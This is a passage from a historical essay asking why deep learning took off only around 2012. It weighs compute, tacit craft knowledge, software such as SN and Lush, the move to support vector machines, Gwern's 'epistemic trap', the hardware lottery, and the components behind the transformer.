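Researchers can use theory to choose which combinations to try. Cross-entropy follows from probability theory, and good starting weights follow from analysing how a signal changes as it passes through the layers. Researchers had both ideas by the end of the 1980s, which is consistent with this. Theory is much less help with dropout, which looks like a way to damage a network. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) explains dropout as a way to average the predictions of a huge number of networks with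 little computation. It also compares dropout to sex in evolution, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

Dropout is the best candidate for an idea that could have been found sooner. Karpathy's re-run suggests that a weak form of it would have helped even the 1989 network, with about twelve days of training. Averaging several networks was already a familiar technique in the 1990s, so dropout wasn't a huge step from there.

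Dropout also made a big difference. On the 2010 ImageNet photographs, Hinton and colleagues' network had an error rate of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best existing method, which used no deep network, had 45.7%. So without dropout, their network would have done worse than the existing method, even with the same chips and photographs. That is hard to reconcile with Hinton's later view that only data and computing power were seriously lacking.

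But the experiments that established dropout were expensive by 1990s standards. On MNIST, the best earlier result for a plain network without distorted images was 160 mistakes in 10,000. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when the researchers also dropped a fifth of the pixels. These networks trained for 3,000 passes, and the smallest that the researchers describe had about 1.3 million weights:

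6 × 1.3 million × 60,000 × 3,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

One such run would have taken a mid-1990s workstation more than ten months. The researchers also compared several network sizes and had to choose settings such as the limit on the weights. Somebody in 1995 could have thought of dropout and tried it for a week or two, but the improvement might well have been too small to be sure of.

### What it costs to find an idea

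In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured more systematically how much computing power it takes to find new ideas. He listed 36 innovations used to train two large language models from 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He was asking whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting computing power, and he thinks limits alone probably wouldn't. About half of the innovations needed no more FLOP than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half could have been developed with eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies were using in 2023.

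Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is very little by today's standards but was out of reach in 1997. ASCI Red could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a year if it ran at its Linpack speed without a break, so the training would have taken about 60 years. At their combined peak speed of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight H100s can do ASCI Red's year of work in just over an hour.

Barnett treats nine of the 36 as needing negligible FLOP, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Of the other 27, only three would have fitted into a year on ASCI Red: a memory-saving way to run the transformer, the AdamW optimiser that Karpathy used, and a method for splitting words into pieces. The published experiments behind the transformer itself took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 15 months on ASCI Red. These figures all exclude failed experiments.

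The comparison exaggerates the problem because researchers use the machines they have, and Barnett points out that they could probably have made the same discoveries with less compute. In his data, the FLOP used to develop a new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year. Going back 20 years from the transformer at that rate gives about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for 1997, which a workstation of the time could do in two hours. That number is too rough to take literally, but it shows that how much compute an idea takes depends a lot on when people look for it.

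The minimum computing power needed is easier to judge for the ideas in the table, because each makes little difference in networks below a certain size. A researcher in the 1990s could have found a use for cross-entropy and, with some luck, for dropout. Shortcuts and the exact rule for starting weights had no visible benefit until networks had dozens of layers, so more people or more money in 1995 would probably not have led to their discovery much sooner.

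## How much depended on craft knowledge and software?

Craft knowledge and software probably account for only a year or two of the delay. In the 1990s a few laboratories got neural networks to work well while many others struggled, even though the successful ones had published their methods. Their papers left out some of the necessary know-how, and outsiders couldn't easily get the best software.

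### The laser nobody could build from a paper

Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have but their papers do not convey. A well-known study of it, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Laboratories twice tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

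Contact didn't guarantee success either, because people with working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other groups built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with aluminium banister rail.

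The 1989 paper on LeCun's zip-code network leaves out some details needed to reproduce it. For example, the wiring between two of the layers follows a scheme that "will not be discussed here". Karpathy had to guess the wiring and the starting weights, and his version still worked. But he had years of experience with such networks, and a newcomer in 1990 might not have guessed so well.

### What the craft consists of

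Part of the craft is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves at every step. In the tiny network with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a target of 2, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the error from 0.5 to about 0.16. A learning rate of 1 moves both weights to 2.5 and the output to 6.25, so the error rises to about 9. A learning rate of 0.001 only reduces the error to 0.496.

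The inputs need scaling too. Recording an input in grams instead of kilograms makes its values 1,000 times larger. The error then changes 1,000 times faster with the network's weight for that input, and the right weight is 1,000 times smaller. A suitable learning rate is therefore a million times smaller, so no single rate suits both this input and one left in kilograms.

Bugs in neural network code are harder to notice than bugs in ordinary programs. If a programmer forgets to multiply by the slope of the S-shaped hidden units, the program doesn't crash and the network still learns, but less well than it should. This is because the slope is always positive, so in a network with one hidden layer every weight still moves in the right direction on each example. An experienced programmer checks the calculation by changing a weight slightly and measuring how much the error changes. In the small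 network above, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.498002, a rate of −1.998, which is close enough to the −2 that backpropagation gives.

Craft knowledge also included knowing when to keep training a network that seemed stuck. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained a network with four hidden layers of S-shaped units. The units in the top hidden layer soon switched off almost completely, which slowed learning in all the layers, but they recovered by themselves around the hundredth round of training. In a similar network with five hidden layers they never recovered, and at the fiftieth round nobody could have told which of the two outcomes to expect.

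People wait longer if they know that success is possible. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a physicist describes the patience needed to start a home-made helium–neon laser: "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it".

Experience also reduces the computing needed to find good settings. Suppose a network has three settings, with five plausible values for each. Trying every combination takes 125 runs. At three days per run, as for the zip-code network in 1989, that is just over a year, while an experienced practitioner might need only a handful of runs. Karpathy's laptop trained the rebuilt network in 90 seconds, so it could have run all 125 combinations in about three hours. Some of the expert laboratories' advantage therefore came from slow computers, and it shrank as computers improved.

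### Ten layers with the wrong starting weights

The rule that Glorot and Bengio describe as common in 2010 gives each weight a random starting value between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. It looks sensible, but it is slightly too small. With 100 units in every layer, it works out like this:

1. The weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so their typical size (standard deviation) is 0.1/√3, or 0.058.
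2. Each unit adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1, multiplied by these weights. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total has a typical size of √100 × 0.058 = 0.58.
3. The next layer receives signals of size 0.58 and passes on signals of size 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.33.
4. After ten layers the size is 1/243, or about 0.004.

This assumes S-shaped units centred on zero, which pass small signals on almost unchanged. The error signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back. A weight learns at a rate equal to the signal from below multiplied by the error signal from above. The bottom layer gets a strong input and a faint error signal, and the top layer gets the reverse, so at the start every layer learns roughly 240 times too slowly. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find the rates so similar across layers.

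Widening the range by a factor of √3, to ±0.173, fixes the problem by raising the typical weight to 0.1, which gives the total in step 2 a typical size of 1. In networks with five hidden layers, Glorot and Bengio's version of this rule cut the error on artificial pictures of overlapping shapes from 27.2% to 15.6%. On the MNIST digits it cut the error only from 1.76% to 1.64%, so a laboratory working on digits had little reason to suspect its starting weights.

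Glorot and Bengio trained networks with about 5 million weights and judged each learning rate after 50 million examples. Each of these runs takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or nearly a year on a mid-1990s workstation. Seeing the problem takes much less computation than training the network. Glorot and Bengio tracked the size of the signals in each layer on 300 test images, and the workstation could have passed that many images through an untrained network of this size in about a minute. Researchers in the 1990s had enough computing power to diagnose the problem if they had thought to check the signals.

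### How the craft reached print

*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recorded much of what good practitioners knew, including how to scale inputs and choose learning rates. The chapter began as a 1996 workshop talk called "The BackPropagation CookBook", and according to its abstract, such tricks "are rarely exposed in serious technical publications". It appeared in *Neural Networks* (Orr and Müller, 1998), a collection of tricks of the trade by several groups.

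Publishing craft knowledge did less to spread it than one might expect. *Efficient Backprop* recommends starting weights with a typical size of 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, which is exactly what Glorot and Bengio derived twelve years later for layers of equal width. Until then they had used a different, common rule, even though Bengio was a leader of the revival and their paper cites the chapter on other points. Researchers probably did not need the better rule while most networks had only two or three layers.

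*Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* was also badly timed, appearing in 1998 as researchers were leaving neural networks. The second edition (Montavon, Orr and Müller, 2012) added 14 years of further tricks and came out in the same year as AlexNet.

### A simulator for sale

A program lets people use some of the craft knowledge of programmers they have never met. Collins calls a method "turnkey" when somebody has packaged the procedure so well that users no longer need the tacit knowledge. Software should be much easier to package this way than lasers, because every copy of a program is identical.

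LeCun and Léon Bottou wrote the first version of their simulator, SN, in 1987 for the Amiga, a home computer. They described it in *SN* (Bottou and Le Cun, 1988). Users wrote short programs in Lisp, and SN ran the heavy arithmetic with fast built-in routines. Bottou recalls in *Neuristique s.a* that this first version could already train convolutional networks.

SN didn't circulate freely. Neuristique, a French company that Bottou and about a dozen friends founded in 1988, sold licences to research organisations, and AT&T developed its own internal version. According to the history on the Lush website, AT&T released its code in 2001. Bottou, LeCun and a colleague combined it with other free software in 2002 to make Lush, a complete free system. Researchers who wanted to try convolutional networks in the 1990s, when the method was losing favour, therefore had no free access to the software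 its inventors used. But the software also helped a competing method, since it ran some of the first support vector machines.

Researchers could get other simulators for free. An undated list from FUNET, a Finnish software archive, includes the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, the Rochester Connectionist Simulator and Pygmalion. By the mid-1990s a student with a Unix workstation and a network connection could download a working backpropagation program, but no revival of neural networks followed.

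SN's influence came later and spread largely through people. In April 2026 LeCun recalled that he and Bottou built SN's engine for handling tables of numbers in 1992, and that PyTorch, one of today's main frameworks, still uses the engine's naming convention. Two of LeCun's students who had started out using Lush helped write Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, which is why *SN code* (2024) calls SN the grandfather of PyTorch.

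### Programs that do the calculus

Before the 2010s, a researcher who invented a new kind of layer usually had to work out its backward step by hand, program it and check it for silent bugs. Automatic differentiation removes this work. The researcher writes only the forward calculation, and the program derives the backpropagation step:

1. As the network runs, the program records each operation and the numbers that went into it.
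2. Every operation has a fixed rule. In a multiplication, the rate for one factor is the rate for the product times the other factor. In an addition, each term gets the same rate as the sum.
3. The program starts from the error, goes through the record in reverse and applies the rule for each operation.

Automatic differentiation works for any network built from operations the program knows, however complex the design. Dean dates Theano, an early deep learning framework with this feature, to 2010. Theano derived the formulas before the network ran instead of recording the operations as it ran. Caffe, from the early 2010s, concentrated on speed, and each of its layer types had a hand-written backward step. PyTorch followed in 2016. Chintala (2023), one of its creators, traces its differentiation system indirectly to a university library called autograd. His team copied the name, thinking it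 was the standard term.

How much time automatic differentiation saved depended on how long training took. Suppose deriving and checking a new layer by hand takes a day. If training takes three days, automatic differentiation shortens the experiment from four days to three. If training takes ten minutes, it turns one experiment a day into dozens. So it would have helped a little in 1990 and a great deal after 2012, when researchers with fast chips were trying one design after another. 1cademy's *SN (Deep Learning Tool)* contrasts months of work in SN with minutes today. That seems exaggerated, since LeCun needed only two months at Bell Labs to beat everyone else's results on the digits.

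Packaged software can also preserve old mistakes. By default, PyTorch's ordinary dense layers have kept the rule that Glorot and Bengio criticised, which draws starting weights from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Normalisation and shortcut connections have made this mostly harmless.

### How quickly others copied AlexNet

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy (2022) argues that inadequate shared computing infrastructure and software held the field back for decades. He calls the many small improvements behind AlexNet the "dark matter" of progress and AlexNet itself the "final assembly". A reader replied with the example of James Watt, whose steam engine leaked until John Wilkinson adapted a technique for boring cannon to make accurate cylinders.

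Most of Karpathy's list is computing and data, in the form of faster chips, bigger hard drives, Google's image search and Amazon Mechanical Turk. He mainly credits these to different people. The software on the list is CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, and it mattered. Alex Krizhevsky used it to write AlexNet's training code by hand, without Theano or any other automatic differentiation tool. The most important result of the revival therefore needed fast convolution on a graphics chip much more than it needed convenient tools.

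The need for craft knowledge didn't delay imitators for long either. Russakovsky and colleagues report that in 2013, a year after AlexNet, the vast majority of entries in the ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks. The same year, a group at Berkeley released Caffe, along with a trained version of AlexNet that anyone could download. If the skill had been as hard to pass on as the laser-building Collins studied, deep convolutional networks would have taken much longer to spread.

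However, the imitators had advantages that nobody had in 1990. Krizhevsky had published his code, the chips were cheap, and everyone knew that the method worked, so they could treat a failed run as a mistake to fix rather than a reason to give up. Some also had the personal contact that Collins found so important. Matthew Zeiler, whose company won the 2013 contest, had been a student in Toronto and then at New York University, where LeCun taught. The quick copying shows that the need for craft knowledge was a small barrier once somebody had succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of how much that need slowed the first success.

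### Would open code in 1990 have helped?

If LeCun and Bottou had given SN away in 1990, more people would have learned to train convolutional networks, and sceptics could have tested them on their own problems. In the 1990s this would mostly have helped with small tasks such as reading digits, because nobody could have trained AlexNet on a workstation of that decade, whatever software they used.

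Later releases give some idea of the effect of free code. Lush was free from 2002, but it led few people outside LeCun's circle to take up convolutional networks. CodeProject's *Neural Network for Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (December 2006) explained to ordinary programmers how to build one that got 99.26% of digits right, slightly better than LeNet 5 in 1995. Readers have since downloaded its files more than 57,000 times. Interest in free code was clearly large, but most vision researchers did not take up convolutional networks until AlexNet.

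SN would have needed major changes to train AlexNet. Bottou says that Lush, its last descendant, is less relevant today because it lacks support for graphics chips. AlexNet relied on new code for those chips, and there was no convenient way to write such code before Nvidia released CUDA in 2007.

Open code could therefore have shortened mainly the last few years of the delay, from about 2007, when an ordinary laboratory could first afford the computing, to 2012. If more people had already known how to train convolutional networks, they might have written the graphics-chip code and wanted a big collection of photographs sooner. That could plausibly have saved one or two years, but saving much more would have required somebody to collect the photographs earlier too.

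## Was it reasonable to give up on neural networks around 2000?

Giving up on neural networks around 2000 was reasonable for most researchers. Support vector machines did about as well on the small data sets of the time, took less work and had a theory behind them. But reviewers and students then came to treat neural networks as a dead subject, which was harder to justify because the networks were still getting excellent results at reading handwriting. This attitude probably delayed the success of neural networks by less than five years, since an ordinary laboratory couldn't afford to train a network like AlexNet until about 2007.

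### How far they had fallen

The best-known evidence comes from the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference, who pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Submissions that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods (ways of approximating difficult probability calculations) were more likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported the remark in 2003 in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. John Platt had invented a widely used algorithm for training support vector machines, so they weren't just complaining about a rival method.

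The correlation doesn't prove prejudice. If the strongest researchers had already moved to newer methods, the papers that still had "neural networks" in the title may have been worse on average. Personal accounts are more direct evidence, and both Hinton and LeCun remember conferences rejecting neural network papers. However, a conference like NIPS rejects most submissions, and few authors think their own paper deserved to be rejected.

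The decline also shows in what researchers published. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) sorted machine-learning papers from 1987 to 2018 by topic. Two of the three largest early topics were about neural networks, and both declined after 2000. The third was planning and reasoning, a part of symbolic AI, and it declined too.

Support vector machines became influential very quickly. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) tracked the algorithms in papers at ACL, the main conference on computer processing of language. Support vector machines first appeared there in 2000, in a single narrow task, and by 2004 they were the most influential algorithm.

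### The case for leaving

Training a support vector machine is a problem with a single best solution, which the program always finds. Two people with the same data and settings therefore get the same answer, whereas a neural network's answer depends on its random starting weights. *Application Of Support Vector Machines To Global Prediction Of Nuclear Properties*, a physics paper from 2006, describes a support vector machine as a kind of network whose training also determines the number of hidden units. With backpropagation, people had to choose that number by rules of thumb and trial and error.

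Neural networks and support vector machines were often about equally accurate. *Support Vector Machines in High Energy Physics* (2008) advised particle physicists not to expect better results from replacing a neural network that worked. Networks did at least as well as support vector machines used without special tuning, and were usually faster on noisy data. The main advantage of support vector machines was that people understood them theoretically. Particle physicists had already spent years adapting neural networks to their problems, so they had good reason to keep them. Newcomers who hadn't done that work had reason to choose whichever method took less work, since accuracy was about equal.

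Neural networks did much worse on photographs. In 2008, at a panel with Ponce and Hebert, LeCun presented results on Caltech-101, the collection of about 9,000 photographs. A convolutional network trained on the labels in the usual way got 20% right. Training it first on the pictures without their labels raised this to 54%. LeCun was the world's leading expert on these networks, so a vision researcher could hardly blame the 20% on a lack of skill.

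The same results also suggest that people left the field too early. In a simpler system with one layer of 96 filters, LeCun replaced the usual S-shaped function with the absolute value, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers. Accuracy on photographs rose from 16% to 51%. This one-line change is closely related to the ReLU, which did almost nothing for Karpathy's rebuilt digit network. Because the absolute value helped so much with photographs even in a small system, researchers could have found it without a faster computer if more of them had been working on the problem.

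### The case that it was prejudice

Defenders of neural networks usually point to handwritten digits, where convolutional networks did very well throughout this period. Simard and colleagues list results on the MNIST digits. All of the programs below trained on distorted copies of the digits as well as the originals:

| Method | Distortion | Test digits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Simple | 1.4% |
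| LeNet 5 (1998) | Simple | 0.8% |
| Several smaller convolutional networks combined (1998) | Simple | 0.7% |
| Improved support vector machine | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network (2003) | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network (2003) | Elastic | 0.4% |

Convolutional networks always held the record or came close to it, so it is hard to argue that they had failed. People sometimes claim that they held it the whole time, but an improved support vector machine beat LeCun's best networks before Simard's group took the record back with a convolutional network.

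The simple distortions shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole digit. The elastic ones imitate an unsteady hand. For these, the program picks a random direction and distance for every pixel to move, then smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move together and the strokes bend without breaking.

The 2003 network was small. It needed about 300,000 multiply-adds per image, and Simard's group trained it for hundreds of passes through 50,000 digits. If that means 300 passes, the total is:

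6 × 300,000 × 50,000 × 300 = 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP

A good mid-1990s workstation would have needed about six days, plus the time to distort the images. The best digit reader of 2003 could therefore have been built several years earlier if somebody had thought of elastic distortions and tried them, and a field loses this kind of progress when people leave it.

Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown in research on a belief that training a neural network required "arcane black magic". They also thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because these were complicated to program. Their own network did without most of the usual tricks, and they suggested that some of those tricks had been needed only because computers were once so slow. If they were right, neural networks' reputation for difficulty was already partly out of date by 2003.

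Neural networks also succeeded at tasks other than recognising digits. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber's 2014 survey, records that a group of neural networks with two hidden layers won a contest held by NIPS in 2003. This was only three years after the conference's organisers made their remark about titles. The contestants couldn't tune their programs to the test data because they couldn't see it.

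A sceptic in 2000 could still have explained away the early successes of neural networks, because they were all on small images. LeCun (2013) lists convolutional networks as a leading method for reading handwriting from the late 1980s and for finding faces from 1993, but for recognising objects in photographs only from about 2009. It was reasonable in 2000 to think that the networks would never get beyond small images, as long as one didn't take this as proven.

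### Gwern's trap

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, offers an explanation in which nobody has to be foolish or prejudiced. He drafted it in 2019, and it runs as follows:

1. When computers are slow and data are scarce, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge into a program. A general method that has to learn everything from data does badly.
2. People and money go to the methods with the best results, so the general method loses both.
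3. Nobody then runs the large experiments that would reveal how much it gains from scale, or the many failed ones needed to get it working.
4. Computers keep getting cheaper anyway. Eventually a single graphics chip is enough for a few people with hardly any funding to try one idea after another and beat the best existing results, and everybody switches.

By the fourth stage there is a hardware overhang, meaning that available computers could already run a method that nobody has yet made work. This is why the change looks sudden from outside. Gwern calls the whole process an "epistemic trap" and concludes that neural networks would not have succeeded in the 1970s in any alternate history. He thinks that even introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

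Part of this comes from an older argument among AI researchers. Sutton (2019) wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run, but that most researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed. Gwern adds that researchers might do this even if they know better, because they can't publish results from a computer that doesn't exist yet.

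The claim that general methods look bad at small scale is only partly true of neural networks. They did look bad on photographs, where LeCun's network got 20%. But 60,000 examples were enough for convolutional networks to match or beat every other method on digits, and networks were slightly ahead of decision trees on the pronunciation task with 1,000 words. So people could see neural networks doing well, though only on tasks that most of them didn't care about.

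Funding also held up better than the argument requires. DARPA's programme ran until the mid-1990s and Japan's until 2002. From 2004 the Canadian research institute CIFAR supported a small group that included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. By then the field lacked people. A professor can keep going on a small grant, but not if students avoid the subject because they think it will ruin their careers.

Gwern's argument about failed experiments is stronger. He argues that somebody with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers, but that finding those techniques would have taken many failed runs on the same machines. Barnett's figures for what it takes to develop new ideas support this for most of the modern techniques, but less well for elastic distortions or the absolute value, which needed only a workstation.

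The last stage fits the dates very well. Cireşan's group broke the digit-recognition record in 2010 with one graphics chip, and AlexNet used two. The large exception is a network Google published in 2012, which learned to recognise cats and ran on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. This was before AlexNet's success, so a rich company was already willing to spend its way out of the trap. Without the Toronto group, the breakthrough might have come only a year or two later.

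Gwern is right that nothing like AlexNet could have been trained in the 1970s. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1970, would have taken about 1,500 years to train it. But his argument does little to settle whether neural networks could have succeeded in 2002 instead of 2012. Researchers without funding had to wait until they could afford the experiments themselves, and even a little funding would have shortened the wait. A few hundred thousand dollars for computers in 2003 would have shortened it by several years.

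### The hardware lottery

Gwern treats computing power as a single quantity that gets cheaper. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the type of machine matters too. She uses the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost. Ordinary processors were badly suited to them, and the graphics chips that suited them well were designed for games.

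Hooker overstates the problem when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". LeCun's group had been doing it since 1989, and ASCI Red, which could have trained AlexNet, was made of PC chips. But training large networks on ordinary processors cost more than a university could pay.

Her idea works better as an explanation of why support vector machines won. A standard support vector machine compares every pair of training examples. A thousand examples make about 500,000 pairs, which a 1998 workstation could handle easily. The 1.2 million photographs that AlexNet learned from make about 7 × 10¹¹ pairs, over a million times as many. Support vector machines therefore suited the computers and data sets of 1998 very well, but the winning entries in the first ImageNet contests had to use simpler versions that avoid the comparisons. A neural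 network's training time grows only in proportion to the number of examples, but this advantage made little difference while data sets were small.

Neural networks were unlucky in their hardware for decades, but then very lucky that computer games had led to fast graphics chips. Cireşan's group found a graphics chip 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of the same year. That is a little over five doublings, or eight years if processors double in speed every 18 months. Without computer games, a student with one machine might have had to wait until about 2020 for the speed that Krizhevsky had in 2012, though large companies with thousands of processors would probably have got there sooner.

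Hooker acknowledges that claims like these are hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Her comparison of two projects is about as close as one can get. In 2013, a year after Google's cat network, another group did the same task with four graphics chips and two processor cores.

### What graph should people have believed?

Gwern asks this question about himself. He says he is usually willing to trust a trend on a graph, but can't remember seeing one for neural networks. In his later essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he calls the benefits of scale hard to prove in advance. But researchers had published relevant graphs by 1993.

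*Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs, deals with a practical problem. Training every candidate program on all the data took too long, so people tested the candidates on a small sample and kept the best one. The researchers warned that this could pick the wrong program. In their illustration, the best of three programs at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. They proposed extrapolating instead, using two formulas for a program trained on n examples:

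test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The test error falls towards a limit, a, as the number of examples grows, and the training error rises towards the same limit because more examples are harder to fit. The average of the two errors is therefore a, which one can calculate from a small sample.

Suppose that program A, trained on 10,000 examples, gets 5.5% of the test examples and 4.5% of the training examples wrong, while program B gets 6% and 2% wrong. A has the lower test error, but with more training data its test error would approach 5% and B's would approach 4%. If α is 1, the gap between each program's test error and its limit halves whenever the training data double. Both programs would then get 5.3% of the test examples wrong at 15,000 training examples. At 60,000, A would get 5.1% wrong and B 4.3%.

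The Bell Labs group used the method to decide whether to train a new version of LeNet with more filters on all 60,000 digits, which would take three weeks. After tests on up to 12,000 digits, the formulas predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. The group trained it, and the result agreed well with the prediction. This was 27 years before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws for language models. Two of the five Bell Labs researchers, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, went on to publish the modern form of the support vector machine, so the people who built this rival to neural networks knew that small tests could mislead.

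The method wouldn't have predicted AlexNet, though. It assumes that the program can't fit its training data perfectly. A network big enough to memorise the data has a training error of zero, so the formula always puts the limit at half the current test error, and the network goes below that limit once it has enough data. The curves were also about digits, so they didn't show what would happen with photographs.

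In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested how well programs could choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers, so nobody had to label the data by hand. They trained four simple methods on up to a billion words, 1,000 times more than anyone had used for this task, and accuracy was still climbing steadily at a billion. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%.

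Banko and Brill also found a trick that worked only at small scale. Letting several methods vote on the answer improved results when there were less than a million words of training data, but made them worse when there were a billion. A researcher with an ordinary data set would have published the voting system as an improvement. Six years before Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet, they told the field to spend less effort comparing methods on small data sets and more on building large ones.

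But their graph supported using more data, not using neural networks. Gwern cites the paper among cases where a neural method eventually overtakes its rivals, which is misleading because the only neural method in it was a single-layer perceptron. All four methods improved with more data, and nobody could have inferred from their curves that a deep network would improve more.

Results on MNIST had the same weakness. Simard's group noticed that, with simple distortions, its ordinary network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network eight years earlier. The group thought this was probably due to a better error measure and computers about 30 times faster, which allowed much longer training. Anyone who plotted these results would have seen neural networks improve as computers did, but would also have seen the error rate of support vector machines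 fall from 1.4% to 0.6% on the same digits.

A graph of error against size for several convolutional networks trained on photographs could have helped settle the matter. Nobody drew one, but computers were fast enough to make it possible before AlexNet. Training a Toronto network on tiny photographs in 2012 took about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken roughly three months on a PC of about 2002, ten times faster than a mid-1990s workstation. A laboratory with ten PCs could have trained ten networks of up to that size over a summer, if somebody had first labelled 50,000 small pictures. The idea of planning for faster hardware already existed, since Moravec had been forecasting since the 1990s that computers would soon be fast enough for much more capable machines. Showing that error on tiny photographs fell as networks grew might not have convinced everybody, but it would have been much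 better evidence than a score on Caltech-101.

### How long could the delay have lasted?

The history of graphics chips helps to put a limit on how much time prejudice could have wasted:

- 2004: Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung publish an ordinary neural network that runs on a graphics chip, 20 times faster than on a processor.
- 2006: A group at Microsoft that includes Patrice Simard trains convolutional networks on a graphics chip, up to four times faster than on a processor.
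- Late 2006: Nvidia announces CUDA, which it releases to programmers in 2007.
- 2009: Hinton's group uses CUDA to train a speech network.
- 2010 to 2012: Networks trained on graphics chips break the digit record, then win the traffic-sign and ImageNet contests.

Training AlexNet was hardly practical before CUDA. If a processor of 2006 sustained about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a graphics chip four times faster would still have needed more than a year to train it once. Programming the chips was also awkward, because calculations had to be written as instructions for drawing pictures. CUDA and the new chips that came with it removed both problems, so about five years passed between the first practical opportunity and AlexNet.

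Few people took the opportunity. Understanding AI reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and that Nvidia's share price had dropped 70% by the end of 2008. The journalist who runs the site was a computer science student at Princeton in autumn 2008, and he got the impression from both the lecture and the textbook that neural networks were a backwater. Hinton was so pleased with his speech results in 2009 that he told about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, but when he then asked the company for a free one, it refused.

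Hostile opinion can't account for all five years. Even if vision researchers had been enthusiastic in 2007, they would still have had to collect a large set of labelled photographs, which took Li's team about two years, and write fast convolution code for the new chips. They could have done both at once and had something like AlexNet in 2009 or 2010. Speech researchers already had the recordings they needed, and Hinton's students beat the established methods on TIMIT only about two years after CUDA came out.

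These dates apply to laboratories with ordinary budgets. A sponsor with a million dollars for computers and a few million more for photographs could have funded the same experiment by about 2002, but it would have had to choose neural networks just as nearly everyone else was abandoning them.

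## Could transformer language models have been built years before 2018?

Google could probably have trained a small GPT in 2007, eleven years before OpenAI did, if it had had the design. It had the computers and more than enough text. A supercomputer centre of the mid-1990s could have trained only a much weaker model, and at that size the transformer has little advantage over older designs. Nobody had the design at either time, because many of its parts date from 2014 to 2016.

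### Where the parts came from

| Part | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word vectors | 1986 | Represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar words close together |
| Fast weights | 1991 | Store what a network has just read in weights that keep changing |
| Attention | 2014 | Connects each word of a translation to the relevant words of the original |
| Adam | 2014 | Adapts the step size for each weight |
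| Word pieces | 2015 | Split rare words into common fragments |
| Shortcut connections (modern form) | 2015 | Keep deep networks trainable |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Keeps the signals at each position at a similar scale |
| Attention without recurrence | 2017 | Processes all the words of a text at once |

The family-tree network of 1986 learned a vector for each person. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio's group trained a network that learned vectors for ordinary English words by predicting the next word of a news story from the few words before it. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors, which was a lot of computing for a university at the time.

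Early neural translation systems read a sentence step by step, compressed it into one list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. Attention removed the need to compress the sentence this way. *Compositional Attention* (2021) recounts that researchers first added attention to step-by-step (recurrent) networks as a kind of memory, and its success led them to ask whether they needed the recurrence at all. Recurrence is slow because the network can't process a word until it has processed all the words before it, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains.

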